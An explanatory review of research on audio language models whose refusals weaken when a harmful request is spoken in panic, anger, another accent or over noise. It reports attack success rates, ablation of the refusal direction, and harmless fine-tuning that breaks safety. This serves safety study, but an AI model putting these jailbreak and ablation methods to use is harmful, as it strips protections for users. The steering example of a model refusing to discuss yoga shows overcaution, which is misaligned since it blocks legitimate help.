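# Why refusal training can fail when the voice changes

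## How a spoken request leads to a refusal

An audio language model takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. Its speech encoder is a network that turns the sound into a sequence of vectors. Developers want such a model to refuse the requests that a text chatbot would refuse, such as requests for help with a crime. But some models that give no harmful answer to a request in a neutral voice can give one when the same voice speaks the same words in panic. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) counted harmful answers from Alibaba's open model Qwen2-Audio to 4 of 95 harmful requests spoken neutrally and 38 of the same 95 spoken in panic. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, rose from about 4% to 40%.

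Delivery, which researchers also call the paralinguistic part of speech, is how someone speaks the words: tone, emotion, speed, pitch, loudness and accent. Wording is what a perfect transcript would keep. A frightened speaker normally changes both at once, so experimenters have to separate them. Adding "please hurry, there is no time" to a request changes the wording, even if a flat voice reads it out. To change only the delivery, a speaker can read the original request in a shaking voice. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in their survey of attacks in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, with a separate group for attacks that process the recording itself by adding noise, reverberation or compression. Below, "edited speech" means a recording whose words stay the same while its delivery or background sound changes.

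### From sound to the first word of the answer

*Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model in the opening case processes a recording. Software first resamples the recording to 16,000 measurements a second. It then slides a 25-millisecond window along the signal in steps of 10 milliseconds and computes the energy in 128 frequency bands for each window. The result is a mel-spectrogram, a picture of the sound over time that still shows pitch, loudness and pace. A speech encoder, initialised from OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper-large-v3, turns this picture into vectors. Each vector covers about 40 milliseconds, so a four-second request becomes roughly 100 vectors.

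*Whisper-AuT* (2026) describes Whisper as the usual starting point for audio language models and cites earlier evidence that Whisper's middle layers carry information about sounds other than speech. An encoder built for transcription therefore retains more of the signal than the words.

The projector then maps the encoder's vectors into the input space of the language model. It often shortens the sequence too. In the experiments of *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026), between 6.25 and 12.5 vectors a second remain after this step. The backbone, the text language model inside the audio language model, processes these vectors the same way it processes the vectors of written words. Each of its layers updates an activation vector at every position in the sequence, and the activation at the last position yields a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The highest-scoring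 token usually becomes the first token of the answer.

That first token says a good deal about what will follow. Refusals tend to begin with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", compliant answers with "Sure" or "Here". Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, turn this into a number. They combine the scores of a fixed list of refusal openers, do the same for a list of compliance openers, and subtract:

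G = log Σ exp(score of each refusal opener) − log Σ exp(score of each compliance opener)

A higher G means a stronger lean towards refusal. In the stored outputs from Qwen2.5-Omni, another Alibaba model, all 300 refusals began with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". G is still a proxy, and its sign agreed with automatic judges on 81% of 180 complete outputs, and less often when G was close to zero.

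In a system that transcribes first, a speech recogniser writes down the words and a separate text model answers the transcript. If the recogniser produces the same transcript for the calm and the panicked recording, the text model receives identical input, so delivery can affect the answer only by causing recognition errors. An audio language model, in principle, has no such bottleneck. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared audio language models with transcribe-first systems that used the same backbone. On sorting news items by topic, the model Ultravox and its transcribe-first counterpart gave the same answer on nearly every item (agreement of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its counterpart, scoring between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks that can be solved from the words alone. Billa also found that transcript words emerge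 in the backbone's later layers, where pitch and loudness can still be read, so the model forms something like a transcript while keeping information about delivery.

### Refusal training, and why it reaches speech

Developers teach models to refuse mainly through supervised fine-tuning and learning from human preferences, the two approaches that *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) singles out. Supervised fine-tuning uses harmful requests paired with example refusals, and each training step makes those refusals slightly more probable. Preference training compares two answers to the same request, making the better one more probable and the worse one less so.

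Chu and colleagues used a form of preference training, direct preference optimisation, for Qwen2-Audio. Each training item holds an input x with audio, an answer that human annotators marked good and an answer they marked bad. For any answer y, let

s(y) = log [ P(y given x) / P_ref(y given x) ]

where P is the model in training and P_ref a fixed copy of the model as it stood before this stage. So s(y) measures how much more probable the answer has become. The loss for one item is −log σ(β · [s(good) − s(bad)]), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly differences count. At the start both values of s are zero and the loss is 0.69; when β times the gap reaches 2, the loss has fallen to 0.13.

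The good answer to a harmful request would be a refusal. However, the loss covers only the inputs in the training set, so training doesn't directly shape how the model responds to a kind of voice missing from that set. That response depends on how the model generalises. Chu and colleagues credit this stage with better factuality and adherence to desired behaviour, but do not mention any collection of harmful spoken requests.

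In many designs, the model can refuse spoken requests because its backbone learned to refuse written ones before anyone attached an encoder. *Alignment Is All You Need* keeps the backbone frozen and trains only the projector, so the backbone retains whatever it learned about refusing. A spoken request can then trigger a refusal to the extent that its vectors affect the later layers as the written request's would. This is consistent with Foo and Lee's evidence that refusal in five audio models depends mostly on the backbone's middle-to-late layers.

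Translation offers a parallel to speech. Wang and colleagues put 572 harmful prompts into 14 languages and found that an internal direction computed from English prompts alone also controlled refusals in the other languages. But Llama-3.1-8B, a text model from Meta, complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts in the weaker languages. If speech behaves like another language, spoken requests should share the refusal mechanism used for text, but some should fail to trigger it.

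Speech is not a late addition in every model. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining that mixes text, images, audio and video from an early stage. Its purpose-built speech encoder was trained on 40 million hours of audio and emits one vector per 160 milliseconds. A component called the Thinker writes the text of the answer, and the Talker voices it. Text and speech may share more of their processing from the outset in such a model, so results from older designs may not apply to it.

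### The refusal direction

The internal direction in Wang's experiments comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless written instructions through each of 13 chat models, recorded the activations at the positions just after the instruction, and averaged each group. With m_harmful and m_harmless for the two averages at a given layer and position, the refusal direction is their difference, scaled to length 1:

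r = (m_harmful − m_harmless) / |m_harmful − m_harmless|

Every layer and position gives a candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, while changing little else in the model's behaviour. For a new request with activation h, the projection h·r measures how far h extends along the chosen direction r.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose m_harmful = (5, 4) and m_harmless = (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.8, 0.6). The projection of the harmful average onto r is 5 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 6.4, and that of the harmless average is 1.4. Suppose a harmful request in a neutral voice produces h = (5, 3). Its projection is 5.8, well on the harmful side. If panic moves the activation to (2, 3), a distance of 3, the projection drops to 3.4, which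 is nearer the harmless average. If panic moves it to (2, 7) instead, a distance of 5, the projection stays at 5.8 because the movement is at right angles to r. The change in the projection therefore depends on the direction in which the activation moves, as well as how far.

The direction's meaning depends on which prompts go into the two averages. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts refused with non-refused prompts. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) contrast harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. They do not scale the result to length 1, so their projections are not on the same scale as those in other papers. Foo and Lee keep the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, but their harmless prompts came from templates and were phrased differently from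 the harmful ones, so they call their direction refusal-linked and do not claim that it encodes harmfulness.

It is also not settled whether one direction is enough to explain refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals and found them geometrically distinct, although pushing a model along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two further results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found that families of directions can produce refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model can represent a request as harmful in one direction while the direction for refusing stays inactive. A model might therefore represent a panicked spoken request as harmful and still answer it.

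### Probe, ablation and steering

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that tests whether information can be read from a model's activations. Billa recorded activations for 1,000 utterances at nine layers, fitted linear probes on 80% of them and tested on the rest. In Qwen2-Audio, the probe accounted for 63% of the variation in pitch at the first layer and 48% at the last, so pitch could still be read at the last layer, but less accurately. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. Linear probes can also miss information that the model stores nonlinearly.

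Ablation removes a component of the activations to test whether behaviour depends on it. Ablating the refusal direction r replaces the activation h with h − (h·r)r. In the example, this turns the neutral request (5, 3) into (0.36, −0.48), whose projection onto r is zero. When Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and position, the models stopped refusing most harmful instructions. Foo and Lee ablate one layer at a time, which shows at which layers the removal affects refusal. Any removal does some damage, so much of the evidence comes from comparing a targeted removal with a random one of equal size. When Billa erased text-related information from Ultravox, its accuracy at sorting news fell from 82.9% to zero, while a random erasure with the same number of dimensions left it at 78.9%. On emotion recognition, the random erasure alone cut accuracy from 40.8% to 18.9%, so a drop on that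 task after a targeted ablation is weak evidence that the model relied on the removed information.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations and observing what changes. In the example, adding 5r to the harmless average (1, 1) gives (5, 4), the harmful average. Arditi and colleagues used steering to make models refuse harmless requests. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Steering shows that adding a vector along a direction is enough to change behaviour, but ordinary inputs may change behaviour through a different mechanism. Adding a large enough vector can also damage the model's other abilities.

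### Four explanations

Researchers can use probes, ablation and steering to test competing explanations of the panic result. The most common explanation is narrow safety data: training covered refusals in only a few kinds of voice. Guo and colleagues object that this does not fully explain why a model that reliably refuses a request in text fails to refuse it in another medium. They point to representation drift, the change in a model's internal vectors when the same words arrive in another voice or medium. But narrow data could still be the cause, with drift as the mechanism, because training may have failed to correct the drift for lack of spoken examples.

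A third account puts the fault in one place, the link between speech and the refusal direction. According to the fourth, the model treats the tone as a reason to answer. Qian and Li suggest that Qwen2-Audio may behave like a crisis responder when it hears distress, and *Now You Hear Me* (2026) suggests that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, relies too heavily on vocal emotion as a sign of the speaker's intent. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) contains a kind of test that could count against this fourth account. A caller authorises a large bank transfer in identical words, once calmly and once in fright, and the frightened call should go to a member of staff. A model that ignores the fear in this test is unlikely to be answering harmful requests out of concern.

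All four need harmless requests as a control. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that faster speech made Gemini-2.5 refuse more harmless requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refuse fewer. A drop in refusals of harmful requests may therefore be part of a general change in how readily a model refuses any request.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow safety data | Failures cluster on voices missing from safety training; adding refusals in those voices repairs them | Failures persist on voices that the safety data covered well |
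| Representation drift | The further a voice moves the activations, the fewer the refusals; undoing the shift restores them | Large shifts leave refusals intact, or undoing the shift helps no more than a random correction |
| Weak link to the refusal direction | Altered delivery lowers the projection on r while probes still detect the harm; restoring the projection restores refusal | Answered and refused requests have equal projections, or restoring the projection changes nothing |
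| Tone taken as a reason to answer | Distress lowers refusals more than emotionally empty edits of similar acoustic size, above all where help seems urgent | Emotionally empty edits work just as well, or the model ignores distress where it should matter |

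## What happens to refusals when only the delivery changes

All four explanations assume that delivery alone can make a model answer a harmful request. The most direct evidence is Qian and Li's experiment on Qwen2-Audio, which tested four deliveries besides the neutral and panicked ones. They took 100 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and used a commercial text-to-speech system to record each one in all six deliveries. They discarded five requests after quality checks and gave the model one recording of each of the remaining 95 per delivery.

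| Delivery | Harmful answers (of 95) | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 150 |
| Panicked | 38 | 185 |
| Angry | 35 | 175 |
| Fast | 32 | 235 |
| Commanding (different speaker) | 29 | 140 |
| Whispered | 28 | 120 |

Every altered delivery produced at least seven times as many harmful answers as the neutral one. No single property of the sound accounts for this. The whispered recordings were slower than the neutral ones, and the fast recordings were much faster. Pitch varied far more in the panicked voice than in the neutral one, but slightly less in the commanding voice.

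The altered deliveries also drew harmful answers to mostly the same requests. Qian and Li found that 40 requests got a harmful answer in at least one of the same speaker's five deliveries. Panic accounted for 38 of them, so anger, speed and whispering together added only two. The other 55 requests got no harmful answer in any delivery. One reading is that some requests are close to the point where refusal fails, and almost any departure from a neutral voice is enough to make it fail. If there were separate weaknesses for fear, anger and speed, those deliveries would more likely have drawn harmful answers to different requests.

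The attacks' success also varied by subject. Across all six deliveries, at least one recording got a harmful answer for 10 of 15 requests about self-harm and 10 of 17 about illegal activities, but for only 4 of 14 about hate speech. These groups are too small to rank the subjects with confidence.

### How well the experiment isolates delivery

Qian and Li equalised the loudness of the recordings and used one female synthetic voice for five of the six deliveries. That voice could not go low enough for the commanding delivery, so they used a male voice for it. The 29 harmful answers to the commanding delivery may come from the tone, the change of speaker or both. Without this delivery, the number of requests that failed at least once falls from 44 to 40, so most of the effect does not depend on it.

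To check that the words survived, Qian and Li used word error rate, which compares a transcript of the recording with the original text and counts the wrong words. They dropped the three requests with an error rate of 5% or more. This threshold is strict, since one wrong word in a twelve-word request gives a rate of about 8%. The check shows that the words could be recovered from the recordings, but not that Qwen2-Audio recovered them equally well in every voice. They list remaining recognition differences as a limitation.

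Mishearing is still a poor explanation for their result. They counted an answer only if at least two of three automatic judges classified it as harmful and it contained more than 50 tokens of substantive harmful content. A model that had misheard the request would rarely produce such an answer.

Another comparison separates emotional wording from emotional voice. When Qian and Li added urgent, angry or authoritative phrases to the requests and had a flat voice read them, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 11 of 95. It gave harmful answers to 44 when an emotional voice read the original wording, and to 48 when both the wording and the voice were emotional. The 44 counts requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of six recordings, so each request had several chances to get one. The panicked recording alone is a fairer comparison with the 11, and it still drew 38 harmful answers. The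 increase from 44 to 48 could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

The evidence for other models is weaker. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 95 requests in at least one of six recordings, compared with about 2% for one neutral recording. Some of that increase may come from having six attempts. Qian and Li also report 21.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 39.8% for SALMONN, an open audio language model, compared with 2% to 7% for neutral speech and text controls. Neither figure is a whole number of requests out of 95, so they probably come from different samples or from averages. Qian and Li treat both figures as descriptive.

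Qian and Li also tested human speech. Three people each read 20 of the requests, and 25 of the 60 recordings in a coached panicked voice got harmful answers (42%, close to the synthetic result), as did 19 of the 60 in a commanding voice. However, they report no neutral readings by the same people, so it isn't clear how many of these requests would have succeeded in an ordinary human voice.

### Twenty edits on nine models

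Results were less uniform in a much larger experiment, *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers turned 2,497 openly harmful requests and 2,203 whose harm is less explicit into neutral synthetic speech, then made 20 altered versions of each recording. Some versions changed the speed, the pitch or the volume of the opening second, others added background noise, and the rest used a celebrity's voice, a laugh or a scream.

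The table shows the attack success rate on unedited recordings of the openly harmful requests, and how many percentage points that rate changes with each of five of the 20 edits. The GPT-4o figures come from a subset of 262 requests because the full test would have cost too much.

| Model | Unedited | 1.5 times faster | Half speed | Pitch rising in steps | Crowd noise | Scream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
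| BLSP | 47.5% | −2.6 | +2.8 | −4.3 | +0.8 | −1.1 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | +0.2 | −0.8 | −8.1 | −6.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | +1.1 | −4.4 | −5.1 | −7.7 | −3.7 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | +14.3 | +13.3 | −27.6 | +16.1 | +18.0 |
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | −22.9 | +16.8 | −1.0 | +27.6 | +20.7 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | −0.5 | +2.2 | +5.6 | +4.4 | +0.4 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6% | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.6 | −1.6 | +5.5 |
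| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | −2.2 | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.9 | −8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.4 |

Changes in delivery can sharply raise or lower the rates of the two SALMONN models. Making the first second of the recording much louder raised SALMONN-7B's rate by 21.4 points, and machine noise raised it by 20.3. Pitch that climbed in steps cut it from 31.4% to 3.8%. Faster speech had opposite effects on the two models, raising SALMONN-7B's rate and lowering that of the 13-billion-parameter model. Even SALMONN-7B's rate rose only on openly harmful requests, and on less explicit ones faster speech lowered it by 4.2 points.

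Making the opening second louder raised SALMONN-7B's rate slightly more than a scream did. The added volume expresses no distress, so the speaker's apparent fear cannot be the whole explanation for this model.

Qwen2-Audio, which responded so strongly in Qian and Li's test, gave fewer harmful answers under 19 of the 20 edits. The exception was faster speech, which raised the rate by 1.1 points. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed. Its baseline of 0.7% represents two requests out of 262, and its largest increase on openly harmful requests was four more.

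Edits that barely change the average result can still change the results for individual requests a lot. Cheng and colleagues also applied 32 combinations of audio edits to each of 262 requests and counted a request as broken if any version got a harmful answer. The share of broken requests rose from 13.3% on the unedited recordings to 48.8% for Qwen2-Audio, and from 0.7% to 8.4% for GPT-4o. But each request had 32 attempts with edits and only one without, so random variation in a model's answers would also raise the share.

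Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments accompanying their survey. Across ten open models, the average success rate was 7.1% for plain spoken requests and 45.8% when success with any of 20 voice variations counted. Some variations also changed the language, so delivery does not explain all of the increase. Such results measure how often an attacker succeeds given many tries, not the effect of a single change in voice.

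### Why faster speech adds 30 points in one study and 1 in the other

The results conflict most for Qwen2-Audio with speech at about 1.5 times normal speed. Qian and Li's count rose from 4 to 32 of 95, an increase of 29.5 percentage points, while Cheng and colleagues found an increase of 1.1 points on the same model.

Chance cannot explain a gap this large. With 95 requests, the 95% confidence interval around Qian and Li's result for fast speech is about 25% to 44%, while the upper limit for neutral speech is 10%. With 2,497 requests, Cheng and colleagues' rates have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points.

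The judging doesn't differ enough either. Cheng and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, and required at least 50 words. Qian and Li included the same classifier among their three judges and set a similar minimum length. Three volunteers rechecked Qwen2-Audio's answers to 262 unedited recordings in Cheng and colleagues' test and counted between 39 and 45 harmful ones, compared with Llama Guard's 35. A strict judge would have been strict about both the neutral and the fast recordings, so strictness would affect both rates more than the difference between them.

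Differences between the two sets of requests may explain part of the gap. Qwen2-Audio's baseline was 16.8% in Cheng and colleagues' study and 4.2% in the other, so the model answers their requests more readily. Cheng and colleagues drew on four collections, and their set may contain more borderline requests that the model already answers in a neutral voice. That would leave fewer requests where a change of voice could produce a harmful answer. But about 83% of their requests got no harmful answer at baseline, so a rise of 30 points was still possible. Both studies also took requests from AdvBench.

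The fast recordings differ more. Qian and Li had the synthesiser speak each request again at 235 words a minute. Cheng and colleagues compressed the neutral recording in time while keeping its pitch. Compression shortens every sound and pause by the same proportion, whereas a synthesiser speaking quickly may also change the melody and the relative lengths of sounds. Qian and Li measured 10% more pitch variation in their fast recordings than in their neutral ones, so tempo was not quite the only difference.

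The neutral voices also came from different companies, and Qwen2-Audio is sensitive to the choice of voice. In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on 246 harmful requests in several synthetic voices without emotion. It gave harmful answers to 18 requests in the default American voice, and to 38 in each of two others, an American male voice and a female one. An ordinary change of speaker therefore raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. That is well short of 30 points, but it shows that a result from one synthetic voice may not carry over to another.

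A decisive test would run both kinds of fast speech on the same requests. Qian and Li withheld their recordings and code to limit misuse, so other researchers would have to rebuild the set. Until someone runs that test, the 30-point increase is best treated as a finding about one set of recordings. The general claim that speed alone weakens Qwen2-Audio's refusals remains unsupported.

### Emotion, and how strongly it is expressed

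A third test of Qwen2-Audio also found no large effect. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, synthesised all 520 AdvBench requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions, each at low, medium and high intensity. They guided the synthesiser with recordings of actors and kept the speaker's characteristics fixed. At least three listeners had to agree on the emotion and its intensity before a recording entered the set of 8,320. The models always output the highest-scoring token, which removes random variation between attempts. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer followed the request and contained harmful information.

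Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the neutral recordings, 1.5% of the fearful ones and 1.2% of the angry ones. Its rate was highest for sad recordings, at 2.8%. Qian and Li reported 40% for panic and 37% for anger.

Their panicked voice may simply have been more extreme. It was about 23% faster than the neutral one in words per minute, while Feng and colleagues' fearful recordings were on average only 6% shorter than their neutral ones. Yet even the strongly fearful recordings cannot have had much effect. The 1.5% is 23 harmful answers out of 1,560 across the three intensities. If all 23 had come from the 520 strongest recordings, the rate there would be only 4.4%.

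Other models reacted more, but the most dangerous emotion varied from model to model. Anger raised MiniCPM-o-2.6's rate of harmful answers from 3.3% to 8.0%. Disgust raised SALMONN-13B's rate from 72.9% to 81.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 3.1% to 4.8%. SALMONN-7B and SpeechGPT gave harmful answers most often when the voice was neutral.

Feng and colleagues conclude that moderate emotion is often the worst case, and several of them repeat the finding in the later survey. The evidence is limited. For each model, they compared intensities only within the emotion that had produced the highest rate, and medium intensity was worst in five of the ten models. Some of those five margins are very small. For Qwen2-Audio and sadness, the counts at low, medium and high intensity work out to 12, 18 and 13 of 520.

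The two largest differences do not fit the pattern of moderate emotion being the worst case. MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave harmful answers to 3.5% of mildly angry requests, 3.7% of moderately angry ones and 16.9% of very angry ones. SALMONN-13B gave harmful answers to 88.1% of requests spoken with mild disgust, 72.3% with moderate disgust and 82.7% with strong disgust. The results show that stronger emotion does not always mean weaker refusal, but they give little reason to expect moderate emotion to be the worst case in an untested model.

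### Accents and ordinary differences between voices

Changing the accent barely changes the average success rate. Peng and colleagues tested 12 models and found averages of 22.1% for both the default American voice and a British accent, 23.8% for an Australian accent and 24.5% for an Indian one. They write in the introduction that accents from outside the United States tend to raise the rate, but call the effect minimal in the results section. The averages fit the second description better, particularly since the American male and female voices scored 23.5% and 23.4% without any change of accent.

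But averages over 12 models can hide opposite effects. Spirit LM's rate of harmful answers rose from 27.2% to about 40% with each of the three accents, while SALMONN-13B's fell from 38.6% to 19.1% with the British one. For Qwen2-Audio, the accented voices produced 22 to 28 harmful answers out of 246, fewer than the 38 from either gendered American voice. Comparing one accented voice with one default voice therefore can't show whether the accent made the difference.

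Other studies report larger gaps between accents. Roh and colleagues found in 2025 that synthetic non-native accents bypassed refusals more often than native ones, according to the survey by Feng and colleagues. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared how harmful a model's answers were when only the accent of the request changed. The harmfulness of Qwen2-Audio's answers differed most between Indian accents and American or Australian ones. For Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, the largest difference was between African accents and English or American ones.

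Cheng and colleagues tested SALMONN with imitations of Kanye West, Donald Trump and Lucy Liu. The survey also counts these results as evidence about accents, but all three people are American, so the test is better read as a change of speaker. For SALMONN-7B, the imitations changed the rate by +12.8, +3.3 and −5.9 points, respectively.

To check the effect of synthetic speech itself, Peng and colleagues also had six people record harmful requests. The average rate over the 12 models was 21.5%, close to the 22.1% for the default synthetic voice, so synthetic speech does not seem to inflate neutral baselines by much. This may not hold for synthetic panic or anger, which might be so exaggerated that they sound unlike anything a person would produce.

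### Failed refusals and misheard requests

An unfamiliar accent or background noise can also make a request harder to understand. A refusal and an irrelevant reply to a misheard question both count as failed attacks, so the attack success rate can fall even if the model's refusals have not improved.

In the emotion experiments by Feng and colleagues, SALMONN-7B refused less often when the speech was angry, but it also gave fewer harmful answers. The share of its answers without a typical refusal phrase rose from 82.7% for neutral speech to 91.3% for angry speech, while the share of harmful answers fell from 34.2% to 22.3%. More than half of its answers to angry requests must therefore have been neither refusals nor harmful. Some may have been vague, and others may have answered a different question.

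Aloufi and colleagues deal with this by scoring comprehension first. A judge model reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer relates to what the speaker wanted. A refusal or a piece of safe advice can pass this test, while an irrelevant answer or a mere repetition of the question fails it. A separate judgement then sorts the answers into refusals, harmless answers, risky answers with warnings and plainly harmful answers. The last two count as successful attacks, and the rate uses only the requests that the model understood:

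success rate among understood requests = (understood requests with a risky or harmful answer) / (all understood requests)

Suppose a model understands all 100 requests in a neutral voice and answers 20 of them harmfully. Over loud noise, it understands only 40 and answers 12 of those harmfully. The attack success rate across all 100 requests falls from 20% to 12%, even though refusal has become less reliable. The model now gives harmful answers to 30% of the requests it understands, up from 20%.

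On 1,400 harmful requests in a neutral female voice, this method gave an attack success rate of 11.4% for Qwen2-Audio. The model refused 46.2% of the requests it understood and gave harmless answers to another 41.9%. So when a model understands a request, a failed attack ends in a refusal only about half the time, and often ends in general advice instead.

The method has weaknesses. One of the paper's co-authors labelled a sample of the answers and agreed with the judge on comprehension in 96% of cases, but on the safety category in only 68%. A generic refusal is also poor evidence of understanding, because "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would fit almost any harmful request, including one the model misheard. The requests that a model still understands through noise may be the shorter or simpler ones, so a fairer comparison would use only requests that the model understood in both the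 original and the edited recording.

Mishearing is a more likely explanation for decreases in harmful answers than for increases. A detailed harmful answer is evidence that the model understood the request, so the increases in Qian and Li's study and in the SALMONN results probably reflect failed refusals. The decreases are ambiguous because Cheng and colleagues judged the harmfulness and length of the answers but didn't score comprehension. The 27.6-point drop for SALMONN-7B could mean that the model refused more or that it could no longer follow the words.

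Mishearing is unlikely to explain the conflict over fast speech, though. Cheng and colleagues measured a rate of 17.9% for Qwen2-Audio at the higher speed. If refusals had weakened by 30 points, to a rate of about 46% among understood requests, the model would have had to misunderstand roughly six in ten of the accelerated recordings for the overall rate to be 17.9%.

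## Which voices the safety training contains

Researchers who blame narrow safety data may mean any of three things. The model may have been trained on no spoken safety examples, so it refuses spoken requests only because its backbone learned to refuse written ones. It may have been trained only on spoken examples in clean synthetic speech. Or it may have been trained on varied speech, but not enough to cover panic, whispering or a noisy street.

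Each situation should produce a different pattern of failures. If the refusal examples are all text, the model should refuse spoken requests less reliably, even in a neutral voice, and adding spoken examples in almost any voice should help. If the examples are clean synthetic speech, the model should refuse reliably when it hears that kind of speech and poorly when it hears other kinds, and more clean examples would do little to improve its refusals when the speaker sounds panicked. If the speech is varied but scarce, failures should be most common for the rarest deliveries and become less common as developers add examples of them.

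Qwen2-Audio is not a clear case of text-only safety training. Qian and Li counted 4 harmful answers to 95 typed requests and the same number to the neutral recordings, so the model refused a calm synthetic voice as reliably as text. Its safety training may have included clean speech. But one model with an unchanged text backbone also refuses most harmful speech, so Qwen2-Audio could have inherited its refusals from text training. In the emotion experiments by Feng and colleagues, most models gave more harmful answers to speech than to text. That fits inheritance better, although five of the six deliveries in their average were emotional. Behaviour alone can't show what a model was trained on, so the remaining evidence is the developers' own accounts.

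### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) contains evidence of both inheritance and varied training. OpenAI found that refusals from its text training carried over to audio. In tests with synthetic speech, 95% of answers to written requests were safe, compared with 93% of answers to spoken ones. The card doesn't give the number of requests, so the difference could be due to chance.

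OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on "a diverse set of input voices" so that it would behave the same way whoever was speaking. To check this, OpenAI compared three of its standard voices with 27 voices from speakers in many countries, and found no difference in when the model refused. In describing the training, OpenAI doesn't say how many voices it used or whether any of them spoke harmful requests. It acknowledges that such tests may miss intonation, emotional tone, background noise and people talking over one another. It also saw anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and poor recording quality weakened the model's safety behaviour. GPT-4o's training may therefore have included varied speakers but too little variation in how and where they spoke.

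It's unclear whether varied training voices explain GPT-4o's steady results under Cheng and colleagues' edits. Most of those edits didn't raise Qwen2-Audio's rate either, although its developers mention no spoken safety data. The two models also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of training voices.

The available descriptions of OpenAI's newer voice models focus on checks during the conversation. The safety section of OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), which introduced GPT-Realtime-2, lists classifiers that can halt a conversation, optional safeguards for developers and usage policies, but does not describe any spoken safety data. GPT-Live followed in July and now powers ChatGPT Voice, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). OpenAI writes in its safety documentation that it used the same infrastructure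 as for its flagship models to train GPT-Live to respond safely, and that the system can steer or interrupt an unsafe answer. This does not show which voices the safety examples used. IT Brief UK reported audio tests on self-harm, psychosis and mania, emotional reliance, violence and sexual content, but these topics do not show how the speakers in the tests sounded.

Such checks also make it harder to judge from a finished product how reliably its model refuses. With GPT-4o, a separate moderation model read transcripts of the user's speech and the model's answer and could block either. Because a transcript leaves out delivery, a voice product may give few harmful answers even if its audio language model refuses unreliably.

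In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, outside researchers Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) write that three open models (Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3, Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni) inherited their refusals from text, and that no audio safety data reinforced those refusals. The researchers assume this and don't test it.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

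Roh and colleagues tested how well these refusals survive further training on harmless data. They fine-tuned each model on part of a collection of 6,083 factual questions, spoken by native speakers in 11 English accent regions. They froze the speech encoders and trained only the backbone, through small added matrices (LoRA). They then tested the models on 520 requests from AdvBench and 939 from SafetyBench, all spoken by a single speech synthesiser.

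They suspected that harmless recordings would do more damage if they resembled harmful requests. To measure the resemblance, they turned each recording into a vector e and calculated the distance from harmless recording i to its nearest harmful neighbour:

d(i) = min over all harmful j of [1 − cos(e_i, e_j)]

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so the distance is 0 when they point the same way. The researchers trained on the closest 25%, 50% or 75% of the questions and compared the results with those from random selections of the same size.

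Which recordings count as close depends on the encoder. One encoder compared transcripts, so it selected questions with similar wording or meaning. Another, WavLM, mainly captured the speaker, the intonation and the recording conditions. Whisper captured a mixture of the two, and recordings with similar Whisper vectors can be about different topics. For example, a question about when the polio vaccine was developed was only 0.015 away from a request for instructions on hacking a corporate network. The researchers also used each model's own encoder.

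The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench after training on 25% of the questions.

| Model | Before training | Random questions | Similar wording | Similar sound | Similar in Whisper | Similar in the model's own encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 5.38% | 87.12% | 34.62% | 33.08% | 58.08% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 13.85% | 20.19% | 2.88% | 21.35% | 14.81% |
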